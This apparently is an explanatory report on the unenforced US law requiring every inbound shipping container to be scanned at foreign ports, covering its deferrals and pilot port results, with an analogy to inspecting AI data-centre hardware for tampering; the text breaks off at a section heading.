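# The US law requiring every inbound shipping container to be scanned, and what it suggests about inspecting AI hardware

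## What the law requires and why it bears on AI hardware

United States law bars a shipping container from entering the country by sea unless it has been imaged with X-rays or gamma rays and checked for radiation at a foreign port. Congress enacted the rule in August 2007, with a starting date of July 1, 2012. It remains in section 982 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Screening and scanning of cargo containers*, but the government has never put it into effect. Instead, according to the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) 2016 report *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas*, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), checks every container for radiation as it enters the United States. CBP marks about 5 percent of seaborne containers as high risk and images those. It opens a container if the image looks dangerous or does not match the cargo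 list.

Operators of AI data centres face a similar choice. They receive thousands of servers (the computers that train and run AI models) and network switches (the devices that pass data between servers), and a hostile intelligence service could have altered any of them between the factory and the rack. Operators can inspect all of them, some of them, or only those that look suspicious. Congress required every container to be scanned for a danger that was also rare and well hidden, and the audits and trials that followed provide a long public record of the results.

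### From the factory to a US port

An exporter fills the container, or a freight consolidator fills it with goods from several shippers, often far from the sea. A truck or train takes it to the port, a terminal operator's crew loads it onto the ship, and a freight forwarder handles the information about its contents. On the American side, a customs broker, customs inspectors, a second terminal operator and a second truck or train are all involved before the importer gets the goods. *Supply Chain Security* (2009), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists these parties and warns that every change of hands could allow a security breach. Many containers also move from one ship to another at an intermediate port, which is called transshipment. These containers are hard for inspectors to reach because they spend comparatively little time ashore and often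 don't pass through a gate.

GAO counted 9.8 million containers arriving in the United States from 611 foreign ports in fiscal year 2008. CBO later put the yearly number at about 12 million, from 453 ports in 130 countries. By either count of ports, a rule about foreign ports needs the cooperation of many governments and companies that have no obligation to the US Congress.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress feared that terrorists would use shipping containers to deliver a nuclear weapon. The nuclear material for a bomb takes up little room. *Detection of Nuclear Weapons and Materials*, a Congressional Research Service report (Medalia, 2010), cites an estimate by five weapon scientists that 26 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 5 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium would be enough. The uranium would fit into a cube 11 centimetres on a side, and the plutonium into a cube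 6 centimetres on a side.

Legislators argued from past cases of people found in containers. In a Senate debate on March 1, 2007, a speaker recalled that guards had found 28 Chinese nationals in two containers at the Port of Los Angeles, and that the Italian authorities had found a suspected terrorist living in a container bound for Canada, with a laptop and two mobile phones (Congressional Record, 2007). Stowaways are weak evidence about the risk of smuggled bombs, but these cases do show that a container can travel a long way with something hidden from customs inside it.

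Nobody could say with much authority how likely the attack was, and the people who tried disagreed. Ed Markey, then a Massachusetts congressman, had repeatedly offered amendments for scanning every container. A statement from his office, *Markey urges scanning for nuclear devices in container ships before they arrive* (2006), claimed that numerous experts thought the attack "highly likely". Medalia (2003), in *Terrorist Nuclear Attacks on Seaports*, had called it a "low-probability but high-consequence threat", and US officials told GAO much the same in 2009. GAO knew of no case in which anyone had used a container to carry a weapon of mass destruction, though smugglers had used containers to move conventional weapons, people and drugs.

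Even an unlikely attack could justify the mandate, because the loss would be so large. The studies that GAO cites put the cost of such an attack on a US port between $58 billion and $1 trillion. A measure that cuts the annual probability of an attack by one in a thousand would be worth $1 billion a year at the top of that range and $58 million at the bottom. Because the loss is uncertain by a factor of seventeen and the probability is close to a guess, people can use this reasoning to argue for or against the mandate, which may be part of why the argument has lasted so long.

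The same fear explains why the law requires scanning at foreign ports. A scanner at the port of Los Angeles could find a bomb only after it had arrived there, and as CBO pointed out, someone could detonate it before the container reached the scanner.

### Screening, scanning and searching

When the House passed the bill, Rep. Jerrold Nadler (2007) of New York said that "twelve million shipping containers enter our ports every year" and complained that the country inspected fewer than six percent of them. Whether that was true depends on what "inspect" means. Officials, reporters and legislators use terms like this loosely, so it helps to know the statutory definitions in section 901 of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*.

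Screening means reviewing information about the goods, such as the manifest, to judge how much of a threat the cargo poses, without examining the container itself. Scanning means using "nonintrusive imaging equipment, radiation detection equipment, or both" on the closed container. Searching means opening the container, taking the contents out and looking at them. The statute uses "inspection" for the whole customs process, which may consist of any of these. By that definition CBP was inspecting far more than six percent in 2007, since its computers already assessed the documents for arriving shipments. Nadler evidently meant only scanning or searching.

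Writers still use the terms for inspection loosely. Chirls writes in *Mid-term money-saver*, a 2026 trade-press article, that CBP "physically" inspects 3 to 5 percent of containers. That is so close to CBO's figure for imaging that it may well include containers that were imaged but never opened. CBO uses "scan" only for the radiation check and "image" for the picture.

The radiation check is passive: a truck takes the container through a radiation portal, a drive-through detector whose large plastic panels register radiation coming from the cargo. When a gamma ray strikes the plastic, Medalia explains, the plastic gives off a flash of visible light, which a tube behind it turns into an electrical pulse that a computer can count. Plastic is cheap in big sheets, but it blurs together gamma rays of different energies, and the pattern of energies distinguishes one radioactive substance from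 another. A simple portal can therefore detect that something is radioactive but can't identify it. Some ceramics contain uranium, and kitty litter may contain uranium and thorium, so harmless cargo sets off false alarms. An officer then has to check the container with a handheld device that can read the energy pattern. According to GAO, a container takes an average of 3 to 5 minutes to pass through the combined scanning system, and another 5 to 10 if an officer uses the handheld device.

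A smuggler can defeat a portal by wrapping the material in something that absorbs the radiation, but how hard that is depends on the material. Plutonium gives off many energetic gamma rays and, by Medalia's figures, about 60,000 neutrons per kilogram per second. Highly enriched uranium gives off only about three neutrons per kilogram per second, and a layer of lead will block its gamma rays, so a portal is least likely to catch uranium shielded with lead.

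An imager sends a beam of X-rays or gamma rays through the container, and detectors on the far side measure how much gets through at each point, producing a map of how opaque the contents are. Uranium and plutonium are extremely dense and block much of the beam, as does lead. A smuggler who adds lead to get past the portal therefore gives the imager a larger opaque object to detect. Medalia writes that this is why Congress required both tests.

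The combination still has gaps. A bomb in a load of paper or food would stand out on the image, but an operator could overlook one among large dense objects or jumbled freight, and could overlook a small lump of uranium even more easily. The image also can't show whether a dense object is nuclear. Henderson (2019), in *Analysis of the Frequency and Detectability of Objects Resembling Nuclear/Radiological Threats*, notes that specialists have generally thought images alone insufficient for this reason. Someone has to look at a dense patch and decide whether to open the container.

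### The text of section 982

Subsection (a) of section 982 dates from the SAFE Port Act of October 2006 and gives the Secretary of Homeland Security two duties. The Secretary must ensure that 100 percent of containers that originate abroad and come off a ship at a US seaport are screened "to identify high-risk containers". The Secretary must also ensure that 100 percent of the containers identified as high-risk, whether by this screening or "through other means", are "scanned or searched" before they leave the seaport. Under the statute, a "scan" can be a radiation check or a picture, so either one satisfies this second duty.

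Under subsection (b)(1), as Congress wrote it in August 2007, a container loaded on a ship in a foreign port "shall not enter the United States" unless it was "scanned by nonintrusive imaging equipment and radiation detection equipment at a foreign port" before loading. The ban applies regardless of a container's risk. It also covers containers that arrive "via a foreign port", so transshipped containers are not exempt. The section exempts only military cargo. GAO observed that the 2007 act did not specify who would run the scanning equipment or pay for it.

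The 2006 version of subsection (b) also provided for scanning every container, but only once the Secretary had determined that the system produced few enough false alarms, could operate overseas and would not significantly delay trade. The 2007 amendment instead set a date and allowed the Secretary to postpone it, two years at a time, over doubts of this kind.

When Congress added the scanning mandate, it left subsection (a) in place, so the government still had a legal duty to pick out suspicious containers and examine them. That duty applied abroad as well as at home. Section 945, the U.S. Code's *Container Security Initiative*, directs the Secretary to identify containers that pose a security risk and to examine or search them in foreign ports before loading. Since 2012, the government has therefore been carrying out one part of the law while putting off another, rather than ignoring the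 law in favour of a policy it preferred.

The two parts rest on different views of how far shipping documents can be trusted. In an August 2007 report in The Vindicator, *All U.S.-bound ships to be scanned 100%*, Markey dismissed the existing system as a paperwork check that relied on shippers' own descriptions. If those descriptions determine which containers are inspected, a shipper who lies well avoids inspection. Officials of foreign governments and international bodies, by contrast, told GAO that scanning everything would lower security by taking people and equipment away from the containers that most deserved attention. Both objections can be right, and how much each matters depends on how reliable the documents are and how scarce inspectors are, which the statute does not establish.

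### The same choice for servers and switches

An implant is a component added to hardware, or altered inside it, so that an outsider can spy on the machine or control it. Fleet inspection means checking the servers and switches in one or more data centres for this kind of physical tampering. There is little public evidence of such tampering, just as there is little of bombs in containers. The reasons for concern are also similar, since many people handle a sealed and complicated object before it reaches someone who has to trust it.

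Shipping containers hold everything from shoes to engine blocks, so an odd patch on a scan may mean nothing. A data centre's servers, by contrast, come in long runs of the same model, so an extra chip on one circuit board among a thousand supposedly identical ones is a much stronger sign of tampering. But if an adversary altered the whole run, the boards would all match, and comparing them with one another would reveal nothing.

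An inspector who cannot examine everything has to choose what to examine. Suppose 100 boxes arrive and one holds an implant. The staff have time to examine five boxes, and examining the box with the implant always finds it.

Full inspection applies a stated test to every unit. It would be certain to find an implant among 100 units, but an operator may have budgeted for only five examinations. The operator must then pay for 95 more or use a test that takes a twentieth of the time and may not be as good.

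Random sampling picks five of the hundred boxes by chance, so no box is exempt in advance. A single altered box has a 5 percent chance of being picked, however much the adversary knows about the procedure. Sampling is more likely to detect widespread tampering. If ten of the hundred boxes are altered, there is about a 42 percent chance of picking at least one of them.

Under risk targeting, staff rank the boxes by suspicion (a broken seal, an unexplained delay, an unfamiliar reseller) and examine the top five. The probability of finding the altered box is the probability, *q*, that it ranks in the top five. Targeting beats random sampling whenever *q* is above 5 percent, which a ranking that contains any real information should achieve. But an adversary who can guess what raises suspicion can lower *q* by putting the implant in the box with the cleanest history. *q* can then fall below 5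 percent, even to zero.

Real tests also miss some implants. If an examination finds an implant only half the time, the chance of finding the single altered box halves under each approach, to 50 percent for full inspection, 2.5 percent for sampling, and *q*/2 for targeting. Examining every unit does not help if the test cannot detect the implant.

An operator also doesn't have to use one method for everything. CBP screens the documents for every container and runs every container past a radiation portal, but it images only the few that look suspicious and opens fewer still. "Inspect everything" is therefore unclear until someone specifies the test. For containers, the dispute has mostly been about imaging, and about doing it in foreign ports.

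The container mandate offers limited evidence about inspecting servers, because full scanning never came into force and nobody has observed whether it would have made smuggling a bomb harder. The absence of known nuclear smuggling by container doesn't show that targeting works either, since we would expect the same if no one had tried. The record is much stronger on how the machines performed in a working port, what they cost, and who refused to cooperate and why. Those lessons apply to servers only where the same causes are present. CBP has no authority to examine a container in a foreign port and, as GAO notes, must ask the host government's customs service to do it. A data-centre operator owns its servers and can hold every one of them for inspection on arrival. The mandate's failure is therefore less relevant to the operator to the extent that it came from CBP's lack of authority abroad,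 and more relevant to the extent that trained people had too many ambiguous images to interpret.

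## How the deadline was deferred

Congress passed two laws that called for scanning every container. President George W. Bush signed the SAFE Port Act on October 13, 2006, and the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act (the 9/11 Act) on August 3, 2007. The laws differed on what the government should do if the technology wasn't ready, and most of the mandate's later history follows from that difference.

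### A readiness test becomes a deadline

The 2006 act required a pilot before wider deployment. The Secretary of Homeland Security had to choose three foreign ports with different features and volumes of trade, start within a year to scan every US-bound container loaded there, and then send Congress a report that covered the "need and feasibility" of extending the system to other ports. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Report to Congress on Integrated Scanning System Pilots* reprints the original wording of section 232(b), which required the Secretary to deploy scanning for all containers "as soon as possible, but not before" determining that the system met six conditions. Three of these, on false alarms, overseas use and delays to trade, have already been described. The system also had to do everything the pilot required of it, work with existing systems and automatically alert staff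 to questionable cargo.

The 9/11 Act kept most of this list but reversed its effect. Scanning would become compulsory on July 1, 2012, unless the Secretary certified that at least two of six problems existed. Five of the six were failures to meet conditions in the 2006 act. If the machines' only flaw had been too many false alarms, the country would have waited indefinitely for better ones under the 2006 act, but the 9/11 Act would have required it to start scanning, because one problem wasn't enough to justify a delay.

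Congress made this change before it had any results from the pilot, which began at its first three ports on October 12, 2007, two months after the president signed the 9/11 Act. CBP officials told GAO that the new law had turned their work from a test of whether full scanning was feasible into the first phase of carrying it out. The statute kept only one formal use for the pilot's lessons, which was to help the Secretary choose a starting date *earlier* than July 2012.

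The law's supporters had reasons not to wait for DHS to approve the technology. The 2006 act let DHS decide when the technology was ready, and because DHS didn't want the mandate, it might never have found the machines good enough. FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*, a 2012 trade-press report, says the department strongly resisted the 2007 measure when legislators introduced it. According to FreightWaves' *U.S. lawmakers say with new technology, it’s time to inspect all inbound*, Rep. Janice Hahn of California said at a 2016 hearing that she believed suitable technology already existed, and that vendors were unlikely to invest in anything better while DHS kept discouraging the idea of scanning every container.

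As the deadline approached in 2012, Markey, who co-wrote the 2007 mandate, said that a nuclear detonation in the United States was "at the very top of Al Qaeda's terrorist targets" and accused DHS of not making a good-faith effort to comply, Security Magazine reported. At a 2014 hearing described in SecurityInfoWatch's *Maritime cargo scanning mandate extended*, Senator Tom Coburn of Oklahoma said that $16 billion for equipment didn't seem like much beside an attack that might cost $1 trillion. On those figures, scanning would pay for itself only if it lowered the chance of such an attack by at least 1.6 percentage points over the life of the equipment, which would be hard to achieve if the attack was as unlikely as officials believed. Coburn acknowledged that scanning everything might not be viable, but he wanted something better than the 2 to 4 percent that CBP was then scanning.

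CBP's leaders thought the money and attention would do more good elsewhere. Jayson Ahern, the acting commissioner, told Congress in April 2009 that the threat of a nuclear weapon in a container was remote, that other forms of transport shouldn't be neglected to prioritize sea cargo, and that legislators should reconsider the requirement. "100 percent scanning is not 100 percent security," he said at the hearing (Caldwell 2016, *The 100 Percent Solution*). Importers and retailers agreed. In a 2014 letter, 70 business organizations called the mandate impractical and said it would harm global commerce without improving security.

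### How an extension works

Under section 982(b)(4) of the U.S. Code, the Secretary may put off the deadline by two years, and then by two more at a time, for containers loaded in "a port or ports". To do so, the Secretary must certify to Congress that at least two of the following conditions exist:

1. Suitable scanning systems are not available to buy and install.
2. The systems raise too many false alarms for use in the supply chain.
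3. It is not possible to buy, deploy or operate the systems at ports overseas. This includes cases where a port lacks the physical characteristics for them.
4. The systems will not integrate with existing ones where they need to.
5. Using the systems would significantly affect trade capacity and the flow of cargo.
6. The systems do not adequately provide an automatic alert to questionable or high-risk cargo, which would prompt trained staff to inspect it further.

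The Secretary must also send Congress a report that states which container traffic the extension affects, gives evidence for the certification, and explains what DHS is doing to start scanning at those ports as early as possible. The extension takes effect 60 days after the report. A year later, the Secretary must tell Congress whether to expect a request for renewal. The law doesn't limit the number of extensions, as U.S. Customs and Border Protection pointed out in its report on the pilots.

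Several of the conditions depend on a word that the section doesn't define, such as "sufficiently", "significantly" or "adequately". The Secretary decides whether the conditions are met. Congress receives the reasons, but the clause doesn't give it a vote on them.

### One extension for every port

DHS could use the clause to excuse ports one at a time or all together, and it first considered doing so one at a time. CBP staff told GAO that this would mean surveying each port that ships containers directly to the United States. They estimated that each survey would take two weeks, plus the time to write the justification for Congress. Each extension lasts only two years, and one team would have needed more than 23 years to survey all 611 ports that GAO counted, if all of them had needed a survey.

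By September 2009, DHS officials had decided that they didn't need the visits, because the last two conditions applied everywhere. They argued that scanning every container would significantly slow trade and that the available equipment couldn't adequately flag an anomaly by itself. Two conditions were enough for an extension, so DHS could issue a single one covering every foreign port.

The argument is stronger for the second condition than for the first. If no machine on the market can raise a proper automatic alert, every port is affected, but congestion varies from port to port. CBP's own report on the pilots had concluded that full scanning was possible, on a limited scale, at quiet ports where most containers come in through the gate.

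International organizations gave GAO another reason against port-by-port extensions. If one port buys scanners and has to recover the cost while a competitor for the same exporters gets an extension, the port that complied is at a disadvantage until the extension ends. Industrial Economics, a firm CBP had hired to study the effects on trade, expected shippers to make this worse by choosing whichever port they thought would delay them least.

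A blanket extension removes that distortion, but it also means a port gains nothing by getting ready early. Ports had little reason to do so anyway. The statute requires the Secretary to set technical standards for the scanners, and representatives of Europe's private port operators told GAO they didn't want to buy equipment until those standards existed. They also wanted to know who would pay for the equipment and run it.

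### Objections from abroad

Foreign governments began to object formally within a year. In May 2008, the European Parliament passed a resolution calling on the United States to repeal the requirement. In June, the members of the World Customs Organization (WCO), which represents national customs agencies, unanimously endorsed a resolution warning of unreasonable delays, congested ports and damage to world trade. Five developing countries argued in a 2009 paper that full scanning would hurt their economies disproportionately. The WCO also sent its senior leaders to Washington to speak to congressional staff. Michael Schmitz, then a WCO director and formerly CBP's general counsel, told Caldwell that this was unprecedented.

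Many of the complaints were about how the United States had imposed the requirement. The European Union called it unilateral and said it implied extraterritoriality, meaning that Congress was legislating for other countries' territory. Officials in Europe, Asia and the Middle East told GAO that scanning would mainly benefit the United States, so they weren't willing to pay for it.

WCO officials and several governments also objected that scanning every container was inconsistent with the SAFE Framework, a set of supply-chain security standards that WCO members had adopted in 2005. CBP was one of the framework's principal authors. Under the framework, customs agencies use risk to decide which cargo to examine, whereas scanning every container treats them all as equally risky before anyone has analysed them. Section 982 also requires the DHS Secretary to keep its implementation "consistent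 with the World Customs Organization framework", so if the objectors were right, the Secretary could not enforce the scanning requirement without breaching another paragraph of the law.

Officials from Honduras and the European Commission told GAO that they might in return require the United States to scan containers bound for their ports. The Commission didn't think scanning would improve security, but said it would find it hard not to ask for the same treatment. CBP officials worried that demands from even a few countries might force them to examine all exports, at the expense of checking imports, because they would struggle to tell where each outbound container was going.

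State Department officials said they had trouble making progress on agricultural exports and chemical registration because foreign governments kept bringing up the scanning law. These governments had an interest in avoiding the cost, so their warnings about trade deserve some skepticism, but their refusal to cooperate was an obstacle whatever their motive.

### The missing feasibility study

By 2009, DHS and CBP were telling Congress that they couldn't scan every container by 2012. GAO reported that October that they had never properly analysed whether it was possible. The 2006 act required an analysis of whether the pilot could feasibly be expanded to other ports, but GAO found that CBP hadn't done one. CBP also hadn't compared the costs and benefits of full scanning with those of the alternatives. CBP officials said the law didn't require them to make this comparison, because Congress,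 not CBP, had imposed the scanning requirement.

GAO recommended that DHS analyze feasibility, fully estimate the US government's costs, conduct a cost-benefit analysis that also covered foreign governments, shippers and consumers, and send the results to Congress. DHS replied that its published reports already dealt with feasibility and costs, and that the recommendation for a cost-benefit analysis should go to the Congressional Budget Office. GAO disagreed on both points. In February 2012, GAO testified to a House subcommittee that CBP still had not assessed feasibility or identified alternatives to full scanning.

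Full scanning may still have been infeasible. No pilot port had managed to scan every container, and DHS had good reason to doubt that hundreds of others would. But without the analysis, nobody could say whether the mandate was impossible everywhere or only at large ports with a lot of transshipment. The difference mattered because the law let DHS exempt individual ports.

Later writers treated the question of feasibility as settled. *Transportation Security*, a 2021 Congressional Research Service report by Elias, Frittelli and Peterman, states that imaging systems "have been determined to be infeasible" for inspecting all containers at seaports, but it doesn't say who determined this.

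### Three extensions, then no public trace

The deadline was July 1, 2012, so the 60-day rule required DHS to report to Congress by May 2, the date on Secretary Janet Napolitano's letter. FreightWaves reported that she deferred the deadline because full scanning would seriously harm trade and slow the movement of goods, and because ports abroad lacked the space and layout to route containers through scanners. Transshipped containers were particularly difficult to scan, because port workers would have to take each one to another part of the terminal and bring it back before it could continue its journey.

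These two grounds correspond to the fifth and third conditions. In 2009, DHS had planned to rely on the fifth and sixth. Replacing the sixth with the third is odd, because space varies from port to port, which makes the third condition one of the hardest to certify for all ports at once.

In August 2010, Rep. Bennie Thompson and two other House members demanded a port-by-port list of the barriers to full scanning and an implementation schedule, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Congressmen Set Aug. 17 Date for DHS to Spell Out Barriers* (2010). Most of Congress was less insistent, and had already accepted in the conference report on DHS's 2010 budget that full scanning wasn't feasible "at least for now" and that, even if it were, it would cost too much and displace other work.

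Napolitano's successor, Jeh Johnson, renewed the extension in 2014 on the same two grounds. A letter from industry groups, published by the apparel and footwear association AAFA (2014), dates his notice to May 5. That was three days late for a July 1 deadline, if the 60-day wait applies to renewals and Johnson sent no earlier report. He was much blunter than Napolitano, writing that full compliance was "highly improbable, hugely expensive" even in the long term, and not the best use of taxpayers' money. He promised instead to pursue the law's "underlying objectives" by scanning more containers abroad and improving the software that picks out suspicious ones.

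Johnson sent the third notice in May 2016. Caldwell, who had testified on the mandate for GAO in 2012, thought that it showed a new willingness to enforce the law eventually. Johnson now wrote that he had committed DHS "to work towards meeting the 100 percent scanning requirement", and the department asked companies and other outsiders for ideas on how to do it, receiving about 30 responses. FreightWaves reported that the request alarmed more than 100 trade associations, which wrote to Johnson in June to urge him to recommend repeal. Neither Caldwell nor FreightWaves mentions which two conditions Johnson certified that year, but in July CBP's head of field operations, Todd Owen, told Congress that he had yet to see an X-ray system that could detect anomalies automatically, which is essentially the sixth condition.

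| Notice to Congress | Secretary | New deadline | Reasons given | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2, 2012 | Janet Napolitano | July 2014 | Harm to trade and cargo flow; lack of space and suitable layouts at foreign ports | FreightWaves |
| May 5, 2014 | Jeh Johnson | July 2016 | Harm to trade and cargo flow; foreign ports physically unable to support the systems | SecurityInfoWatch |
| May 2016 | Jeh Johnson | July 2018 | Conditions not reported; DHS commits to work towards the requirement and asks for ideas | Caldwell |
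| 2018 | Unconfirmed | July 2020, if renewed | No document found | None |
| 2020 | Unconfirmed | July 2022, if renewed | No document found | None |
| 2022 | Unconfirmed | July 2024, if renewed | No document found | None |
| 2024 | Unconfirmed | July 2026, if renewed | No document found | None |
| 2026 | Unconfirmed | July 2028, if renewed | No document found | None |

The third extension expired in July 2018. If later secretaries kept renewing it, they would have done so five more times, most recently in the spring of 2026. Searches for DHS letters, GAO reports and Congressional Research Service papers found no confirmation of any of these later renewals.

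DHS may well have renewed the extension without announcing it. The statute requires the Secretary to inform only Congress, and FreightWaves based its account of the 2012 letter on a copy that its sister publication, American Shipper, had obtained. If DHS instead let the extensions lapse, then on a plain reading of section 982, containers not scanned abroad have been entering the country unlawfully since July 2018.

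Practice at the ports stayed much the same. GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2022) reports that CBP still chose containers by risk and that full scanning continued at only one pilot port. Congress has left the mandate alone, and section 982 still appears in a copy of the U.S. Code updated during the current Congress, which began in January 2025. A law of October 2018 requires DHS to invite proposals for better scanners at least once every five years until "full-scale implementation", but these scanners are for domestic ports, where a scan would come too late to satisfy the 2007 rule.

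### A safety valve or a way to avoid deciding

The extension clause arguably worked as intended. Congress foresaw in 2007 that the technology or the ports might not be ready, and specified what should happen in that case. By 2012 they weren't ready, and without an extension the government would have had to turn away almost all containers arriving by sea, of which there had been about 10.7 million the year before. The clause also required the Secretary to explain the delay to Congress every two years. This may have had some effect, since DHS's request for ideas in 2016 came with the third of these notices.

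A less flattering reading is that the clause let everyone avoid a decision. The clause is written for temporary delays, so each report has to explain how DHS will start scanning as early as possible. But Johnson told Congress in 2014 that DHS was unlikely to be able to comply even in the long term, which is a better reason to repeal the law than to postpone it for two years.

In April 2009, DHS officials gave Napolitano three options, ranging from scanning at the 70 ports that shipped over 90 percent of US-bound containers to seeking repeal of the mandate. She chose to scan at a limited number of high-risk ports, and GAO couldn't establish whether this was a first step towards full scanning or a replacement for it. By 2012, one bill before Congress would have softened the mandate and another would have dropped it if DHS certified that existing programs were sufficient, but Congress enacted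 neither. Legislators could keep supporting full scanning without having to fund it, while DHS continued targeting and importers avoided the delays scanning would cause. The grain exporters' association NAEGA describes an undated reply to industry groups in which a senior DHS official said the department was committed to the mandate and also favoured delaying it until the technology was in place.

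The first reading seems right for 2012, when DHS had already run a working pilot and could still claim to be unsure, but the second fits better from 2014 onwards. In 2014 the ports' trade association, AAPA, observed that only Congress could end the requirement and that DHS would probably keep delaying it every two years. The indecision left foreign governments, port operators and scanner manufacturers unable to tell whether to prepare for a rule that remained in force but that DHS said it couldn't carry out. A limit on the number of renewals would probably have forced Congress to fund the mandate, change it or repeal it. A requirement to complete the feasibility study before the first extension might have done the same.

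## What the trials at foreign ports found

The best evidence on whether full scanning could work comes from a pilot that Congress ordered in 2006. CBP and the Departments of State and Energy announced it that December as the Secure Freight Initiative. It combined equipment from two existing programs. Under the Container Security Initiative, CBP officers at 58 foreign ports asked the local customs service to examine containers that looked risky. Under the Megaports Initiative, the Department of Energy supplied foreign ports with radiation portals. The new program was meant to scan US-bound containers whether or not they looked risky.

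### Seven ports that agreed to take part

At a pilot port, a truck carrying a US-bound container drove through a radiation portal and an imager, one after the other. Software put both results on one screen, which CBP officers could read at the port or in the United States. If either result looked suspicious, the system would alert CBP and the local customs service together, and someone would examine the container further before it sailed.

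The software worked. Security concerns kept GAO's auditors from visiting Port Qasim in Pakistan, but they watched officers in the United States call up the port's scans. Honduran customs officers got their images almost at once and found them useful for catching drug smugglers. The link to CBP's targeting was weaker. The screen had room for a container's risk data, but ports scanned containers on arrival, generally before CBP had received the shipping information. At three ports, GAO saw officers reviewing scans without that information.

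CBP recruited ports by talking to terminal operators and then to their governments, so every port in the trial took part voluntarily. Qasim, Puerto Cortes in Honduras and Southampton in the United Kingdom agreed to full scanning. Together they shipped only 2.4 percent of US-bound containers in fiscal year 2008, and little or none of that was transshipment. To test scanning under harder conditions, CBP added Hong Kong, Busan in South Korea, Salalah in Oman, and Singapore. Port officials told GAO that transshipment made up about half of the US-bound containers at Hong Kong, 87 percent at Singapore and 99 percent at Salalah. But CBP planned only limited scanning at these four ports, typically at one terminal.

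A trial on these terms could make the policy look better or worse than it was. Success at three small, willing ports wouldn't show that large or unwilling ones could do the same. In FreightWaves' *Analyst*, the security analyst James Carafano expected Congress to make that mistake by treating smooth operation at a few truck gates as proof that the whole policy was sound. Poor results at the large ports could mislead too, because nobody had planned to scan everything there.

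### How much each port scanned

The table combines GAO's 2009 figures for imaging, container volumes and US spending. Singapore's volume comes from GAO's testimony of June 2008.

| Port | US-bound containers imaged | Period measured | US-bound containers, fiscal year 2008 | US spending to June 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qasim | 86% | Nov 2007–May 2009 | 29,191 | $7.6 million |
| Puerto Cortes | 78% | Nov 2007–May 2009 | 188,438 | $5.4 million |
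| Southampton | 56% | Nov 2007–May 2009 | 20,687 | $14.2 million |
| Hong Kong | 3% | Feb 2008–Apr 2009 | 894,080 | $5.0 million |
| Busan | 5% | Apr–May 2009 | 720,582 | $13.0 million |
| Salalah | Never started | None | 55,053 | $18.5 million |
| Singapore | Never started | None | 376,846 (in 2006) | $3.1 million |

Together, the three small ports imaged about 77 percent of their US-bound containers. The share falls to about 13 percent when Hong Kong and Busan are included.

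At every port, the share of containers that went through the radiation portal was within two percentage points of the share that went through the imager. Since the machines stood together, the most likely explanation is that containers that reached them usually got both tests, and that most of the unscanned containers never reached them. CBP couldn't tell GAO how many of the unscanned containers had come by truck, rail or ship, because its systems didn't record how containers arrived. The trial therefore can't show how close any port came to scanning all of its truck traffic, which the equipment suited best.

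Unlike the other ports' figures, the rates for Hong Kong and Busan reflect how much scanning the ports would agree to as well as how much they could physically manage, and nobody can separate the two. Hong Kong allowed scanning at one of its nine terminals and Busan at one of its eight. If a port's terminals all handled equal shares, scanning every container at the chosen terminal would have produced a rate of 11 percent at Hong Kong and 12.5 percent at Busan. The actual rates were well below that, partly because both ports let drivers decide whether to go through the imager. CBP officials also told GAO that officers had already marked most of the containers scanned at these two ports as high risk, so there was very little scanning regardless of risk. Busan's rate is also based on only two months of data.

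CBP's container counts need some caution too. Jayson Ahern, then CBP's deputy commissioner, told a House subcommittee in 2008 that Qasim sent about 3,000 containers a year to the United States, Biesecker reported in Defense Daily. GAO's figure for that fiscal year is almost ten times as high. According to FreightWaves' *SFI report throws cold water on box scan law*, CBP scanned 170,564 containers at the three small ports between mid-October 2007 and late May 2008. At the volumes in GAO's table, those ports would have shipped only about 149,000 in that time, so CBP's count probably covers every US-bound container, scanned or not. GAO had to ask CBP to resolve inconsistencies in the scanning data before judging them reliable enough to use.

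### Why the larger ports held back

Hong Kong took part for about 16 months and stopped in April 2009, when its agreement expired. Port officials told GAO that they saw no gain for their own security and that, according to CBP's statistics, scanned containers moved no more easily than others. They also thought that extending scanning to all nine terminals would be unfeasible because of the equipment, the building work and the loss of efficiency.

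Singapore signed a declaration of principles in December 2007, but it and DHS dropped the plan before scanning any containers. Both expected the disruption at such a large and complex port to outweigh the benefits of scanning with existing technology. Salalah agreed to a six-month trial, but its management then raised concerns about the program's scope, its timetable and how to judge its success. As of late 2009, the port had no start date. Defense Daily later reported that CBP was choosing containers there by risk, as it did at ordinary ports.

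Singapore and Salalah were the two ports with the most transshipment, which was the trial's hardest problem, so they were where researchers could have learned the most about it. The ports' reasons for staying out were predictions. These may have been accurate, since terminal managers know their yards, but no one measured the delay at either port.

### Containers that missed the machines

According to Biesecker, Ahern told the House subcommittee, "It's basically gate traffic that you have the opportunity to get." That left out transshipped containers, which workers would have had to haul to the scanners and back between ships. British customs officials told GAO that it wasn't possible to send such containers through the scanners at Southampton, even though the port was small. Some US-bound containers never leave the ship during a port call, and GAO noted that these may be just as hard to scan.

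The Department of Energy tried bringing the detectors to the containers instead. At Freeport in the Bahamas, which wasn't one of the seven pilot ports, it checked stacks of transshipped containers with radiation panels mounted on straddle carriers, the tall vehicles that lift and move containers around a yard. At Salalah, engineers tested mobile radiation detectors that could check containers as they came off the ship, but the port never began regular operations, which would have shown whether the checks caused delays. FreightWaves reported that David Huizenga of the department's National Nuclear Security Administration told senators such methods could work for radiation detection but probably not for imaging.

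The law requires every container to be both imaged and checked for radiation. But in a letter that GAO printed in its report, Huizenga's agency referred to a plan to image only transshipped containers that set off a radiation alarm. Under that plan, uranium shielded with lead could also avoid imaging, because it is the cargo a radiation portal is least likely to detect.

Containers that came to Southampton by rail also bypassed the gate, but workers could lift each one onto a truck and drive it through the scanners for about $60. The terminal operator paid for this at first but stopped in April 2008. Rail containers went unscanned from then on because no one wanted to keep paying.

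Officials at five of the seven ports also worried that the imagers, which use X-rays or gamma rays, could harm drivers and people working nearby. CBP handed out information and held town hall meetings, but Hong Kong and Busan still insisted that driving through the imager be voluntary. This lowered the scanning rate and meant that a driver who was knowingly smuggling something could decline the scan.

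Even at a gate, scanning depends on knowing which containers are going to the United States. At one port, which GAO doesn't name, the terminal operator stopped giving CBP this information for about two months, and officers had trouble working out which containers to image.

### Weather, speed and staff

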